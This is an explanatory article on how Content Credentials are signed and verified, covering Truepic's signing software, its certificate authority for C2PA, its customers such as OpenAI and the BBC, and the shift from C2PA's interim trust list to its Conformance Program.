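# Truepic's signing software and certificate services for Content Credentials

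## What are Content Credentials, and which parts does Truepic supply?

Content Credentials are signed records of a digital file's origin and editing history. They can accompany photos, videos, audio recordings and documents, and they work in much the same way for camera photos and AI-generated images. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a Linux Foundation project, publishes the open technical standard for them. C2PA (2025) says it includes over 300 organisations, institutions and individuals. Truepic, an image-authentication company in San Diego, was one of the six founding members. It sells software that creates and reads Content Credentials. It also built a certificate authority, which issues the digital certificates that the signatures depend on.

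Content Credentials are signed records of what a device or program did when it made a file. Anyone can later check whether the record or the file has changed since signing. Detection software instead examines a suspicious picture and estimates whether it is fake.

### One photo, step by step

Suppose a tenant photographs a flooded kitchen for her insurer with a camera app that can sign images. The app has to produce a manifest, the signed package of provenance data known publicly as a Content Credential. It first writes assertions, which are labelled statements about the file, such as the make of the camera, the time of capture or the location. The C2PA standard defines 20 types of assertion and lets companies add their own, but only two are compulsory. An actions assertion records what the software did to the file (here, "created"), and a hard binding ties the manifest to the bytes of this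 photo.

The hard binding uses a hash, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits, whatever the size of the input. Brightening one pixel changes the hash completely, and C2PA describes finding a second file with the same hash as practically impossible. The app leaves the part of the file where the manifest will go out of the calculation, because inserting the manifest would otherwise change the hash. There are five kinds of hard binding, partly because some cameras have too little memory to hold a whole file while they hash it.

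Next the app hashes every assertion, lists the hashes in the claim, and signs the claim with a private key. This key stays secret on the phone or server, and only it can produce the signature. The matching public key goes out with the file, and anyone can use it to check the signature.

One signature therefore protects the photo and all the assertions, because the hashes are nested. The hard binding contains a hash of the photo's bytes, the claim contains a hash of each assertion, and the signature covers the claim. A validator, the software that reads a manifest, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the recorded ones. If somebody has retouched the photo, its hash no longer matches the one in the hard binding. If somebody has changed the capture time, that assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and rewriting the claim to fit invalidates the signature.

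The signature makes the signer answerable for only some of the assertions. In the current format, the claim has one list for assertions the signer created and another for those its software gathered from elsewhere, and C2PA attributes only the first list to the signer.

The app normally embeds the finished manifest in the image file. Some formats, such as plain text and raw camera files, have no room for a manifest, so it can be stored in a separate file or on a server. Manifests stored this way go through the same checks.

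If the insurer's clerk then crops the photo in an editing program that supports the standard, the program writes a new manifest with its own claim and signature, and lists the original photo as an "ingredient". The full original is usually no longer in the file, so nobody can recompute its hash from the cropped version. The program therefore checks the original when the clerk adds it and records the result in the new manifest. It can also remove some of the earlier assertions, such as the tenant's location, if it records that something was removed. Under the C2PA specification, it may not alter the assertions that remain, or remove the actions assertion or the hard binding. A program that doesn't support the standard does none of this, and the cropped photo will fail the hash check.

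### Why the verifier has to accept the certificate authority

A forger can follow all of those steps. They can generate a key pair in a moment on any laptop, write an assertion that a news agency's camera captured an AI-generated picture, and sign the claim. Every hash will match and the signature will be valid. These checks establish only that whoever held the private key signed this claim over this file, not who that was.

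Certificates are meant to fill that gap. A certificate in the X.509 format, which websites and signed PDFs also use, links a public key to a named holder and has an expiry date. The forger can make one too, with any name on it, so the certificate needs a signature from someone the verifier has reason to trust. A certificate authority (CA) provides that signature after checking the applicant, and can revoke the certificate later. C2PA gives the example of the web, where a CA confirms that an applicant controls a domain name before issuing a certificate for it. For Content Credentials, the holder of a claim signing certificate is usually a product, such as a camera app, because the core standard leaves the identity of people and organisations to extensions.

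The CA has its own certificate, often signed by another CA above it, so the validator follows a chain of certificates. Typically, the app's certificate leads to a subordinate CA, whose certificate leads to a root CA, which signs its own. The validator checks whether the chain leads to a trust anchor, a CA certificate that it accepts in advance. If the tenant's photo leads back to an anchor, the validator can show its user who signed it. Otherwise, the validator can confirm that the photo and manifest belong together, but little else.

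This makes the list of anchors as important as the cryptography, and Truepic sold its certificates partly on that basis. In *The only way for scaled enterprises to get C2PA certificates*, Truepic points out that C2PA's public checking site, Verify, warns users about an untrusted CA. Truepic promises that files signed with its certificates will not trigger the warning.

C2PA chose to keep its own list of trusted certificate authorities (CAs) rather than use web browsers' lists, because checking who controls a domain name doesn't show whether a camera app guards its keys.

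### Why the time of signing matters

A photo may need to be checked after the certificate used to sign it has expired. Suppose the app signed the kitchen photo on 1 March 2026 with a certificate valid until 1 June, and someone checks the photo during a dispute in 2028. Because the certificate has expired, the validator has to establish whether the app signed the photo before June. The date written by the app is poor evidence, since anyone who later obtained the private key could write any date.

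A time-stamping authority (TSA) supplies better evidence. The app sends the TSA a hash rather than the photo, and the TSA returns a signed statement that combines the hash with the current time. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* compares this to a notary service. If the timestamp comes from an accepted TSA, the validator can still treat the signature as valid after the certificate expires. Without such a timestamp, the manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires. A phone with no connection can sign first and add the timestamp later, if it does so before the certificate expires.

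Timestamps also help when a key is stolen. If a thief copies the key and the CA revokes the certificate from 1 May onwards, the March timestamp distinguishes the tenant's photo from anything the thief signs. C2PA lists this as a benefit of the design, because the CA does not have to invalidate every signature made with the key.

Truepic uses the same mechanism. Truepic's *Sign Content Credentials at scale* advertises short-duration certificates, which limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. The service also includes a time-stamping authority (TSA), which matters more when certificates are short-lived because a photo without a timestamp loses its validity sooner.

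### Who does which job

Different organisations can do different jobs in the system. Truepic has worked on most of these jobs, so it is easy to overestimate how much control the company has.

| Job | Who does it | Truepic's part |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | C2PA's Technical Working Group | Founding member of C2PA |
| Making signing software | Any company that implements the standard, including Adobe and Microsoft | Lens SDK, a signing camera for other companies' mobile apps; Truepic CLI, a command-line tool for servers and desktops |
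| Issuing certificates | CAs, including SSL.com and GlobalSign | Built its own CA and offered certificates to other companies |
| Time-stamping | TSAs | Offers a TSA with its CA |
| Keeping the lists of accepted CAs and TSAs | C2PA | None beyond its membership |
| Validating | C2PA's Verify site, and any app or platform that reads manifests | Sells software that checks manifests and displays the results |

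C2PA writes the specifications, and other organisations make the products. Since 2025 it has also run a Conformance Program, which *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes as a formal certification scheme for signing products, validators and certificate authorities. The programme now governs the C2PA Trust List, the official list of trust anchors. Before the Trust List existed, Verify relied on a temporary list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026.

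Customers do not have to buy all the parts from one company. Truepic lets approved customers use its certificates with open-source signing tools or their own software. Truepic's *Authentic Mobile Camera* explains that the company's mobile kits use its own C2PA library rather than the open-source one written in the programming language Rust. Other companies' validators can still read the result because both libraries follow the same specification.

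### How Truepic came to run a certificate authority

Truepic is a little older than the standard. Truepic (2023) and the chipmaker Qualcomm (2024), a business partner, say it was founded in 2016, but the Truepic executive Mounir Ibrahim (2023), in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, dated its work to 2015. Truepic's *About us* lists Craig Stack and Jason Lyons as co-founders.

Truepic's first system, Truepic Vision, relied on the Bitcoin blockchain rather than certificates as the basis for trust. Insurers and other businesses use the service to request photos instead of sending an inspector. It moved each picture to Truepic's servers and then recorded the picture's hash on the blockchain. The blockchain was a reasonable place to keep hashes because it is a public ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed, but every image had to pass through Truepic first.

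Truepic, Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel and Microsoft founded C2PA on 22 February 2021. The coalition combined the technical work of two earlier efforts, the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, which Microsoft and the BBC led. In its founding announcement, C2PA (2021) cited Truepic's work on hardware-secured photo capture in smartphones as one of the advances it was building on. Later that year Truepic raised $26 million, and Biometric Update's *Truepic raises 26m to fight deepfakes and image fraud* reported that some of the money would go towards a kit for putting Truepic's camera in other companies' apps.

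That kit became Lens, which Truepic (2022) launched in January 2022, the month C2PA released version 1.0 of its specification, and previewed from capture to display at C2PA's public event on 26 January. In the release that C2PA (2022) issued the same day, Truepic's chief executive, Jeff McGregor, called Lens "the first C2PA-compliant mobile camera".

Truepic says it then built a CA because the specification "quickly evolved to require PKI" (public key infrastructure, the system of keys, certificates and CAs described above). Keyfactor (2023), which supplied the software for the new CA, adds scale and cost as reasons. Jason Slack, Truepic's director of engineering, told Keyfactor that sending every file through Truepic's vault and every hash to Bitcoin created a bottleneck that Lens customers would soon hit. Certificates allowed a phone to sign a photo without uploading it. Slack also saw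 no sense in buying them from an outside CA, because Truepic was processing hundreds of millions of photos and would have paid a fee for each certificate. As a supplier, Keyfactor is bound to present the decision favorably, but the explanation about fees is easy to believe.

The CA was running by September 2023, when Truepic called it the world's first purpose-built C2PA certificate authority. Its sales pages later called it the "first and only" purpose-built CA commercially available to enterprises. The word "purpose-built" is important to that claim. SSL.com, a general-purpose CA, announced in *SSL.com Joins the C2PA Trust List as a Conformant CA* (2025) that it could also issue certificates for Content Credentials, so by then companies could use a CA other than Truepic's.

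The press-standards body IPTC used Truepic's CA in 2024 for the first phase of a scheme to certify publishers, with the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada as trial participants, and later added GlobalSign as a second CA. By February 2026, Truepic itself seems to have been getting at least some of its certificates from outside. *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates* (2026), a press release from SSL.com, names Truepic among the customers for its new certificates.

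## How does Truepic's software sign a photo or an AI-generated image?

Truepic's Lens kit signs photos and videos on the phone, just after the user takes them. AI-generated images usually come from servers, where customers can sign them with the Truepic CLI, a command-line tool.

The most detailed account of Lens is Truepic's developer documentation, but it is rather old. Truepic's Android and iOS release notes both end on 9 January 2023. The documentation is hosted at what looks like a test address, and Truepic does not seem to have a newer version on its own site. Truepic's undated product page, *Ensure authenticity from the moment of capture*, describes the same main steps, but some of the limits and settings below may have changed since 2023.

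### From opening the app to a signed photo

A company that wants to use Lens registers with Truepic and receives the software and an API key, a secret code that identifies its app. By default, a phone app's key only permits the app to enrol its copy of Lens on that device, according to Truepic's *Developer Registration*. Enrolment can take a few seconds, so Truepic's *iOS SDK Integration 0.0.1* advises developers to start it when the app opens, before the camera appears.

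Lens checks the phone before it allows any signing. On Android, Truepic's *Android SDK Integration 0.0.8* lists separate errors for a rooted phone (one whose owner has removed the operating system's restrictions), for developer mode or USB debugging, and for missing or outdated Google Play services. Lens also stops if attestation fails, meaning that the phone can't produce evidence that the app and device are intact. On iPhones, it uses Apple's App Attest service for this. Because Lens signs at the end of the process, a modified phone could otherwise give it a false location or picture, and Lens would sign it.

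The phone also creates its own key pair. On Android phones that have StrongBox, a separate security chip, Lens can keep the private key there, where other software can't copy it. Truepic's January 2023 release added a setting that turns StrongBox off and keeps keys in software instead. The certificate details that Truepic's documentation lists for each photo don't include where the key was kept, so a recipient may not be able to tell.

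Truepic's CA then issues certificates for the phone's public keys. According to Truepic, Lens enrols each device automatically, so the app's developer doesn't have to do anything at this stage.

The camera stays off until the phone has found its location to within a set distance. The default is 1,500 metres, and a developer can lower it to 3. Lens keeps refining the location after the camera comes on, often to within 3 or 4 metres, but Truepic did not want users to wait 30 seconds or more for that precision. With the default setting, the signed location of a photo taken as soon as the camera comes on could be wrong by almost a mile.

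When the user presses the button, Lens gives the host app (the customer's app) a small preview, which is unsigned. It then does the following, as Truepic's *Overview* of offline capture sets out:

1. Lens collects the data for the assertions and the claim.
2. It requests a timestamp from Truepic's time-stamping authority.
3. It signs on the phone, with one certificate if the timestamp request succeeded and another if it failed.
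4. It passes the signed file to the host app.

A host app that mishandles the file can still lose the manifest after signing. Truepic warns iPhone developers against using Apple's standard function for saving a picture to the photo album, because the function's image format doesn't support the signed metadata. If Lens fails to sign a video, it passes the unsigned recording to the host app through a separate channel, and the app has to track which files are signed.

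The host app can upload the signed file to its owner's server or to Truepic's. Customers use Truepic's server if they want Truepic to check the signature, look up the street address or search the web for copies. By default, Truepic deletes an uploaded file after 30 days, according to its *API Integration 0.0.84*. Signing doesn't require an upload or any of these services, and Truepic moved away from its old system for that reason.

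### Why each phone has two certificates

The certificate for online use lasts at most 24 hours, and every photo signed with it carries a trusted timestamp. The offline certificate lasts up to six months, and photos signed with it never carry a trusted timestamp. Lens checks both certificates when it launches and tries to renew any that will soon expire. A user must open the app online at least once before signing offline. Truepic says that if the offline certificate expires while the phone is offline, Lens can't sign anything until the phone reconnects.

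If the tenant's phone was online when she photographed her flooded kitchen, the photo has a timestamp and the insurer can check it years later. If the flood cut off her connection, the photo has no timestamp and stops validating when the certificate expires. That may be well under six months after she took the photo, because the six months start when the certificate is issued. For example, a certificate issued on 1 January might expire on 1 July, so a photo taken offline on 30 June would validate for only one day.

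C2PA's standard allows the app to add a timestamp after reconnecting, but the Lens workflow has no such step. The insurer's best option is probably to check the photo when it arrives and keep the result, although anyone who reads the file later has to rely on the insurer's records.

Revocation is also easier with the online certificate. Someone who steals an online key can use it for a day at most, so the CA may not need to revoke anything. A thief could use an offline key for months and write any date within that period, since nobody expects a timestamp. If the CA revoked the certificate, the tenant's genuine offline photos would no longer be trusted, along with the forged ones. Truepic enrols each device separately, so the damage would be limited to one phone.

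Truepic says it changes keys and certificates every day for privacy. The certificate is included with the photo, so one that lasted for years would work like a serial number for the phone. With daily changes, a stranger can't use the certificates to connect a photo from Monday with one from Friday. Photos taken offline are easier to connect, because up to six months of them can share a certificate. The daily changes don't affect the assertions, so a few photos with precise coordinates of the same house may still identify the owner. Truepic may also be able to link the certificates, because it enrolled the phone.

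### A sample photo from May 2022

Truepic publishes the full record for one sample photo, taken on an iPhone 12 Pro Max in Rochester, New York. The photo was signed with a 24-hour certificate, valid from 14:56:36 UTC on 31 May 2022 to 14:56:35 the next day. Lens recorded the capture at 16:27:46, about an hour and a half into that period, and the signature is timestamped 16:27:48. If the phone's clock was right, the recorded capture time depends on the phone alone only for those two seconds.

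The manifest has five assertions:

| Assertion | Label in the manifest | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Location | `stds.exif` | A point in Rochester, accurate to 4.7 metres, with altitude |
| Device | `stds.exif` | Apple, iPhone13,4 |
| Date and time | `stds.exif` | 31 May 2022, 16:27:46 UTC |
| Thumbnail | `c2pa.thumbnail.claim.jpeg` | A small copy of the original picture |
| Hard binding | `c2pa.hash.data` | A SHA-256 hash of the file, except for its first 48,737 bytes |

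EXIF is the usual format for camera metadata. The manifest adds a number to the second and third `stds.exif` labels to tell them apart. The manifest has no actions assertion. Lens made this file to version 1 of the specification, but the current standard requires an actions assertion in new files.

The hash excludes the first 48,737 bytes because they include the manifest, which Lens puts in an APP11 segment near the beginning of the JPEG. Lens records the excluded range, and a validator skips the same bytes. They make up about 1.8% of this photo's file.

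The signed claim protects most of the bytes that Lens leaves out of the file hash, including the thumbnail. But a JPEG must start with a two-byte marker, so the manifest can't begin at byte 0, and the skipped range must include some bytes outside the manifest. Neither the file hash nor the signature protects those bytes. Ordinary EXIF metadata also tends to be near the start of a JPEG and may also be unprotected, which is a good reason to read the capture time from the signed assertion. In the sample, the time in the ordinary metadata is one second later than the signed time.

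The certificate names "Demo Org" as the holder and "IOSClaimSigningCA-Staging" as the issuer. Software companies call a test system "staging", so this was a test CA. Truepic's own server marked the signature valid, but the example doesn't show whether a public validator would have accepted the issuer. It is still good evidence of how Lens puts a file together.

### Signing on servers, and the Hugging Face demonstration

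The Truepic CLI has commands to enrol, sign and verify, and it runs on Mac, Windows and Ubuntu. A company can call it from its own software whenever a file is ready. Truepic's *C2PA Signing Toolkit* suggests using it on AI-generated files as they leave the model, on social media uploads after resizing, and on a publisher's existing archive.

Servers don't have a phone's security chip, so the private key has to be stored elsewhere. The CLI works with Azure Key Vault and AWS Key Management Service, cloud services that hold keys and sign on request. An intruder who copies the server's disk doesn't get the key, but one who takes control of the server could still request signatures.

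A server also has no camera for Truepic to control, so when the CLI signs an image as AI-generated, it relies on the customer's software to describe the image correctly. Signing right after generation helps because the software then has a direct record of which model it ran.

Truepic (2023) announced a public demonstration of signing AI-generated images on 5 October 2023 with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Steg.AI, a watermarking company. It had two small web apps, which Hugging Face calls Spaces. In the first, a visitor chose a text-to-image model and typed a description, and the app signed the resulting image and displayed its Content Credentials on top. A screenshot in Truepic's *Identifying AI-generated content from open source models* shows an image of a city street, generated with the model stable-diffusion-2-1 and signed by "Hugging Face Demo".

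The second Space added an invisible watermark from Steg.AI so that it could find the earlier, signed version of a picture that had lost its manifest. A screenshot, for example, doesn't keep the manifest, but the watermark is in the pixels and may survive. The watermark has to go in before the final signature, because it changes the pixels and would otherwise break the hash.

Truepic called the combination "significantly more robust", which is plausible, but its announcement has no figures for how often the watermark survived editing. Recovery also depends on somebody keeping the signed copy. Truepic's Hugging Face page lists both of the demonstration's Spaces as "sleeping", meaning the platform has paused them.

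The public build file for the watermark Space on Hugging Face shows the CLI in use. It downloads the program from a private link, then runs `truepic enroll file-system` twice, with different API keys, to set up profiles called "truepic" and "steg". The command's name suggests that the keys were stored in ordinary files rather than a cloud key store. That seems acceptable for a demonstration but weaker than what Truepic offers its customers.

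### Signing inside the phone's chip

Lens supplies a separate camera and can't change the one that comes with the phone. Only the phone's manufacturer can build Truepic's code into that camera, which helps explain Truepic's work with Qualcomm.

Truepic (2023) first showed the result on 24 October 2023, on Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 3. It could sign both camera photos and images that an AI model generated on the phone. Qualcomm says the signing began as a proof of concept. The signing happens in the chip's trusted execution environment, which is isolated from the main operating system, so malicious software elsewhere on the phone should not be able to read the signing key.

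Truepic's *Embedded transparency at the hardware level* also advertises a single library for manufacturers that writes and signs the claim. If two programs shared the work, an attacker could try to swap the claim as it passed between them.

In September 2025, Truepic (2025) announced that Qualcomm would include Truepic's library in the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5. In the press release, Truepic refers to "billions of devices", which is hard to believe for one high-end chip. Truepic also says the library will "enable" manufacturers and app developers to support Content Credentials, so they still have to choose to use it, and a phone with the chip does not necessarily sign its photos.

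### What is open, and what is proprietary?

Most of Truepic's code is closed, although the C2PA specification is open. Truepic describes Lens as proprietary and supplies it only as a binary, a compiled program without readable source code. The sample photo lists the library that produced it as "Truepic C2PA C++ Library", version 1.2.2, which does not appear to be public. In July 2024, Truepic's GitHub page listed a tool for web developers and several copies of other people's libraries, including a JPEG encoder, but apparently no C2PA library. The Hugging Face demonstration is a partial exception, because Truepic's *watermarked-content-credentials* includes the scripts that sign, verify and upload the images, but the closed CLI does the signing.

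Truepic has compared its product to Red Hat Enterprise Linux, a paid version of the open-source Linux system with extra features and support. The comparison fits the support but not the code, because Red Hat builds on published source code and Truepic says Lens is not built on open-source tools. Anyone can check a Lens file with another company's validator, but outsiders can't read the code that checks the phone or collects the location.

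The main open alternative is c2patool, a command-line tool from the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative that does roughly the same job as the Truepic CLI. It comes with a certificate for testing only, so developers have to arrange their own for real signing. *Using C2PA Tool* advises them to use a key management service or a hardware security module for real signing, and *c2patool 0.26.68* describes how to connect the tool to an outside signing program or a remote service.

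On phones, the gap between Truepic's Lens and the Content Authenticity Initiative's tools is smaller than Truepic suggests in its marketing. The Initiative's *c2pa-android* can sign with a key in StrongBox or in Android's ordinary key store, and the Initiative has published a prototype camera app that takes, labels and signs photos. Hardware keys and signing on the device are therefore no longer reasons to buy Lens. Truepic adds a finished camera with device checks, automatic certificates and timestamps, and a support team. Lens may be worth paying for if an insurer doesn't want to build these itself.

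Some of Truepic's other claims look dated. Its undated *media services* page says that open-source C2PA software can't sign streaming video, which developers should check against current releases. Developers also have more open-source code to choose from, including the Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAI SDK C++ library*. Hanna (2026), in *Introducing Credentio*, announced that Google was publishing its own C++ library, which had already signed tens of billions of AI-generated files and other assets. Starling Lab's *Comfy C2PA Signer* is an open-source add-on that signs pictures inside ComfyUI, a program for running image models.

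Customers could also combine the two approaches, because Truepic let them use its certificates in open-source projects once it had approved them. A developer could therefore sign a file with c2patool and a Truepic certificate. The signature would lead back to Truepic's CA, even though Lens had not checked a phone or controlled a camera. To find out whether Lens took a photo, a recipient has to check the product named in the certificate. In the Rochester sample, this was "Truepic Lens SDK v1.0.0.141 in Lens Demo v1.0.0.141".

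## Who received Truepic certificates, and why did verifiers accept them?

Truepic's CA issued certificates to OpenAI, Hugging Face, the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada. C2PA's Verify site recognised such certificates because Truepic's root certificate was on the Interim Trust List, which in effect let Truepic decide who else to vouch for. C2PA has since moved that decision to its Conformance Program, and it is unclear whether Truepic's CA has a role in the new system.

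### How a company got a certificate

A company first applied to Truepic, which says it assessed each implementation for its "suitability for the intended C2PA use case". Enrolment was instant after that. Truepic's own tools fetched the certificates and signed with them automatically. Customers with other software could use the certificate as a PEM file, a common text format. Truepic included certificates in the price of its software. It told customers that setting up their own certificate authority would take months of paperwork and cost five to six figures.

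Short-lived certificates, which Lens uses on phones, are optional on servers and cost nothing extra. The alternative is to sign everything with one master key, but Truepic warns that replacing that key after a leak can invalidate a company's older images. With separate certificates, Truepic can revoke one without affecting the others.

The CA runs on two programs from Keyfactor, hosted on Amazon's cloud service. EJBCA issues the certificates, and SignServer produces signatures and timestamps. Slack, Truepic's engineering director, told Keyfactor that his team could issue millions of certificates this way. He also said that Keyfactor's consultants, who helped design the system, had halved the time his team expected to spend on it.

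It is harder to find out how Truepic vetted its applicants, because it does not appear to have published a certificate policy. CAs normally publish one to explain who can have a certificate and what the CA checks first. Truepic calls its vetting "rigorous" and lists three certifications (SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 9001), but these cover a company's general security and quality management. The usual audit for public CAs is WebTrust, which Slack described in 2023 as one of the "new challenges" ahead.

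Truepic also advertised "full compliance with C2PA-mandated certificate authority requirements" in 2024. C2PA did not introduce its public Certificate Policy for CAs until the Conformance Program opened in 2025, so Truepic probably meant the specification's technical rules for certificates.

### The chain in an OpenAI image

OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to images from its DALL·E 3 model in 2024. In July of that year Neal Krawetz (2024), in *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates*, took apart the certificates in one of them, a picture of a dog on a beach. Krawetz runs FotoForensics, a site where people upload pictures for analysis. The file had two signatures, one made for DALL-E and a second for ChatGPT. The DALL-E signature had this chain:

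1. OpenAI held the claim signing certificate, which had the name "Truepic Lens CLI in DALL-E".
2. A subordinate CA called "Truepic WebClaimSigningCA" had issued that certificate.
3. "Truepic RootCA" had issued the subordinate CA's certificate.

The ChatGPT signature chained to the same root through a certificate named "Truepic Lens CLI in ChatGPT". Truepic used the same naming pattern in the certificate for the Rochester sample photo, which listed the Lens SDK "in Lens Demo". OpenAI was therefore probably running Truepic's command-line tool on its servers, although a certificate's name can't prove which program made a signature. The Rochester certificate came from a different subordinate CA, for iPhones, so Truepic seems to have divided its CA by platform, which would let it shut down one branch without affecting the others.

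The file did not include the root certificate, which is normal, because a validator should already have its trust anchors.

The timestamps came from DigiCert, a large commercial CA, even though Truepic offers its own time-stamping authority. Truepic therefore could not have backdated one of OpenAI's signatures without DigiCert's help.

### The other recipients

Krawetz also found Truepic certificates issued to the BBC and Hugging Face, the latter presumably for the 2023 demonstration. Truepic's success stories include two more signing projects, one with the production studio Revel.ai on a deepfake video and one with the MIT Media Lab on more than 30 deepfake videos. Truepic doesn't say whether either partner had a certificate in its own name.

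Unlike OpenAI's, the publishers' certificates identify a news organisation rather than a product. IPTC, the press-standards body, checks the publisher, a certificate authority (CA) issues the certificate, and IPTC adds it to its Verified News Publishers List. IPTC launched the first phase at the IBC broadcasting conference in 2024, with Truepic as the CA for the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada.

The German broadcasters WDR and Deutsche Welle joined next. IPTC doesn't say whether they also had Truepic certificates, but they may have, since it mentions GlobalSign only after them. Adding GlobalSign allowed Agence France-Presse, France Télévisions, the Norwegian agency NTB and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ to join.

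IPTC lists each publisher's certificate individually. A validator that uses its list can recognise the BBC without accepting Truepic's root certificate, which would also mean accepting Truepic's other customers.

In July 2024, the Interim Trust List included root certificates for four companies (Adobe, Leica, Microsoft and Truepic) and individual certificates for nine others. The difference mattered commercially because Verify would recognise any certificate that led back to Truepic's root, but only the listed certificate of a company with an individual entry. Adobe, Leica and Microsoft mainly sign for their own products, but Truepic was selling certificates to other companies, so C2PA was relying on vetting rules that the public couldn't read.

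### Krawetz's objection to private roots

Krawetz argued that nobody should trust these chains. Web browsers and operating systems come with a set of root certificates, and he checked C2PA signatures against the set in the Common CA Database, which Mozilla, Microsoft, Google and others manage. Of the more than 2,500 pictures with C2PA signatures that FotoForensics had received, only one had a chain that led to a root in that set. Its signature failed because somebody had edited the picture after it was signed.

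He accepted that private roots are useful for an organisation's own employees or customers. But Content Credentials are meant for the public, and the public had to accept a list controlled by the companies promoting the standard. To make the point, he created his own root certificate and used it to issue certificates in the names of well-known companies. He called this "the same approach used by Truepic". The main differences he saw were that Truepic belonged to C2PA, had its root on the list, and presumably had its customers' permission.

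The comparison is technically correct, but it also applies to the root certificates that browsers trust, because every root certificate is self-signed. Somebody has to decide which ones to accept, so the dispute is over who decides and by what rules.

C2PA (2025) argues that separate lists are ordinary, comparing its own with Adobe's list for signed documents and the European Union's list, which both use the same kind of certificate. It also argues that a CA approved for websites has not checked whether a camera app protects its keys.

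The one exception in Krawetz's collection supports C2PA here. It was a Nikon picture with a certificate from a browser-approved CA, GlobalSign's "PersonalSign 2". The CA had vouched for Nikon's name, which is useful but isn't evidence of how a camera stored its key. If C2PA had adopted the browsers' roots, it would have been harder to get a certificate in the BBC's name, but nobody would have learned much more about the signing software.

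Krawetz's criticism of how C2PA ran its list was better supported. C2PA had introduced the list in December 2023, after he showed its leaders how to forge credentials with a self-signed certificate. Verify began to mark such certificates as coming from an unknown source. But C2PA kept the list private until 28 May 2024, so for about five months developers could read Truepic's name in an OpenAI image but could not independently check it. Companies asked to join by email, and C2PA gave no criteria for approval. Krawetz had seen a handful of requests on the project's chat server but no additions. Every company on the list was a C2PA member.

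C2PA has since conceded part of this, describing the earlier list in its 2025 paper as "internally maintained & unofficial". The strongest argument for a separate list is that it can have rules written for media signing, but in July 2024 this one had no published rules for CAs. Krawetz was right about the list that existed then, but its faults are a reason to run such a list properly and don't show that C2PA should have used the browsers' list.

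### The Conformance Program and the official list

C2PA soft-launched the Conformance Program in June 2025 at a summit in New York, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. To get a signing product approved, a company signs a legal agreement and submits evidence, including a description of how the product creates and stores keys and resists misuse. C2PA adds approved products to a public list. CAs apply separately and must meet the Certificate Policy.

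C2PA also gives each product a maximum assurance level, 1 or 2, based on its security design. The CA writes the level into the certificate. An individual copy of a product can have a lower level than the maximum, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. Google's Pixel 10 phone was the first device to reach level 2.

| | Interim Trust List | C2PA Trust List |
|---|---|---|
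| What is on it | CA certificates and individual companies' certificates | CA certificates only |
| How to join | Request by email | CA meets the Certificate Policy |
| Who assesses the signing product | The CA, or C2PA when it considered a request | The Conformance Program |
| Time-stamping authorities | No separate list | A separate official list |
| New entries | None since 1 January 2026 | Open to CAs that qualify |

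The third row shows the biggest change for a business like Truepic's. Truepic used to assess a customer's product and then issue the certificate. Now a CA on the official list can issue claim signing certificates only for products that C2PA has already approved. SSL.com's guide, *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, requires a customer to provide a conformance letter from C2PA and then pass a legal identity check. In DigiCert's *Issue C2PA claim signing certificates*, customers choose their product from a menu that DigiCert updates daily from C2PA's list.

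Under these rules, a customer could not get the certificate Truepic once offered for "homegrown" software unless C2PA had approved the software first. DigiCert (2026) similarly warns developers that using an open-source signing kit does not make the finished product eligible. The new rules are public, but *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) found that approval depends largely on what applicants report about themselves.

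The two systems overlapped for several months. Until the freeze at the end of 2025, a developer could buy a certificate from any CA and ask C2PA to add it to the interim list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*. C2PA says that content signed while a listed certificate was valid will "always be considered valid against the legacy trust model". The Content Authenticity Initiative says that validators may use both lists but must show users which one a signature relies on. Verify was still using the interim list in February 2026.

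So the 2024 dog picture should still validate as a legacy file if the validator consults the frozen list and, once OpenAI's certificate has expired, also accepts DigiCert's timestamp. When Krawetz examined the interim list, it did not include DigiCert's time-stamping certificate, and he had to look for it on DigiCert's website.

Truepic can probably still issue certificates that older validators recognise, despite the freeze. C2PA stopped adding entries to the list, but a root already on it remains until it expires, so a certificate that Truepic issued under that root this year would still trace back to a listed root. It would not meet the new rules for approved products.

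### Is Truepic's CA still in use?

Truepic was still advertising its "first and only" CA in September 2025, the month SSL.com joined the official list. DigiCert (2025) had joined too by November. SSL.com named Truepic as a customer in February 2026 in *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates*, but said only that its certificates enable Truepic and two other companies to build standard-compliant technology into their products.

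SSL.com doesn't say that Truepic closed its own CA, nor does it say how many certificates Truepic bought or for which products. Truepic could use SSL.com for products that need the official list and keep its own CA for older customers. It could also need its CA for other work, since Keyfactor says Truepic used EJBCA to authenticate developers and phones too.

There is a little evidence that the CA is still running. In August 2026 Keyfactor still described Truepic's use of its software in the present tense, though suppliers often leave customer stories online for years. The seven press releases in Truepic's *Newsroom* from February to October 2026 are about insurance, lending, warranty claims and an award. None announces that the CA has closed, or that C2PA has approved the CA or any Truepic product.

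Truepic's public statements therefore don't establish its official status. C2PA's Conformance Explorer has the current lists of CAs, time-stamping authorities and approved products, and a buyer should check all three for Truepic before relying on the older sales pages. Truepic most likely now buys at least some certificates for the new system from SSL.com. If so, it has partly reversed its 2023 decision to avoid paying an outside CA for every certificate, without explaining why.

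OpenAI's current supplier is also unclear. OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (May 2026) that it had become a "C2PA Conforming Generator Product". It has to use a certificate from a CA on the official list, but it did not say which one. The 2024 chain does not show which CA OpenAI uses now. Anyone with a recent OpenAI image that still has its manifest can read the issuer's name in the certificate.

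IPTC updated its policy for news publishers on 2 November 2026 and now names five eligible CAs: DigiCert, D-Trust, GlobalSign, SSL.com and Trufo. Truepic is not among them, and IPTC doesn't explain the omission. A technical annex allows some other routes. IPTC requires an eligible CA to have a policy on how customers protect their keys, to confirm that the publisher is a registered organisation, and to run a service that reports revoked certificates.

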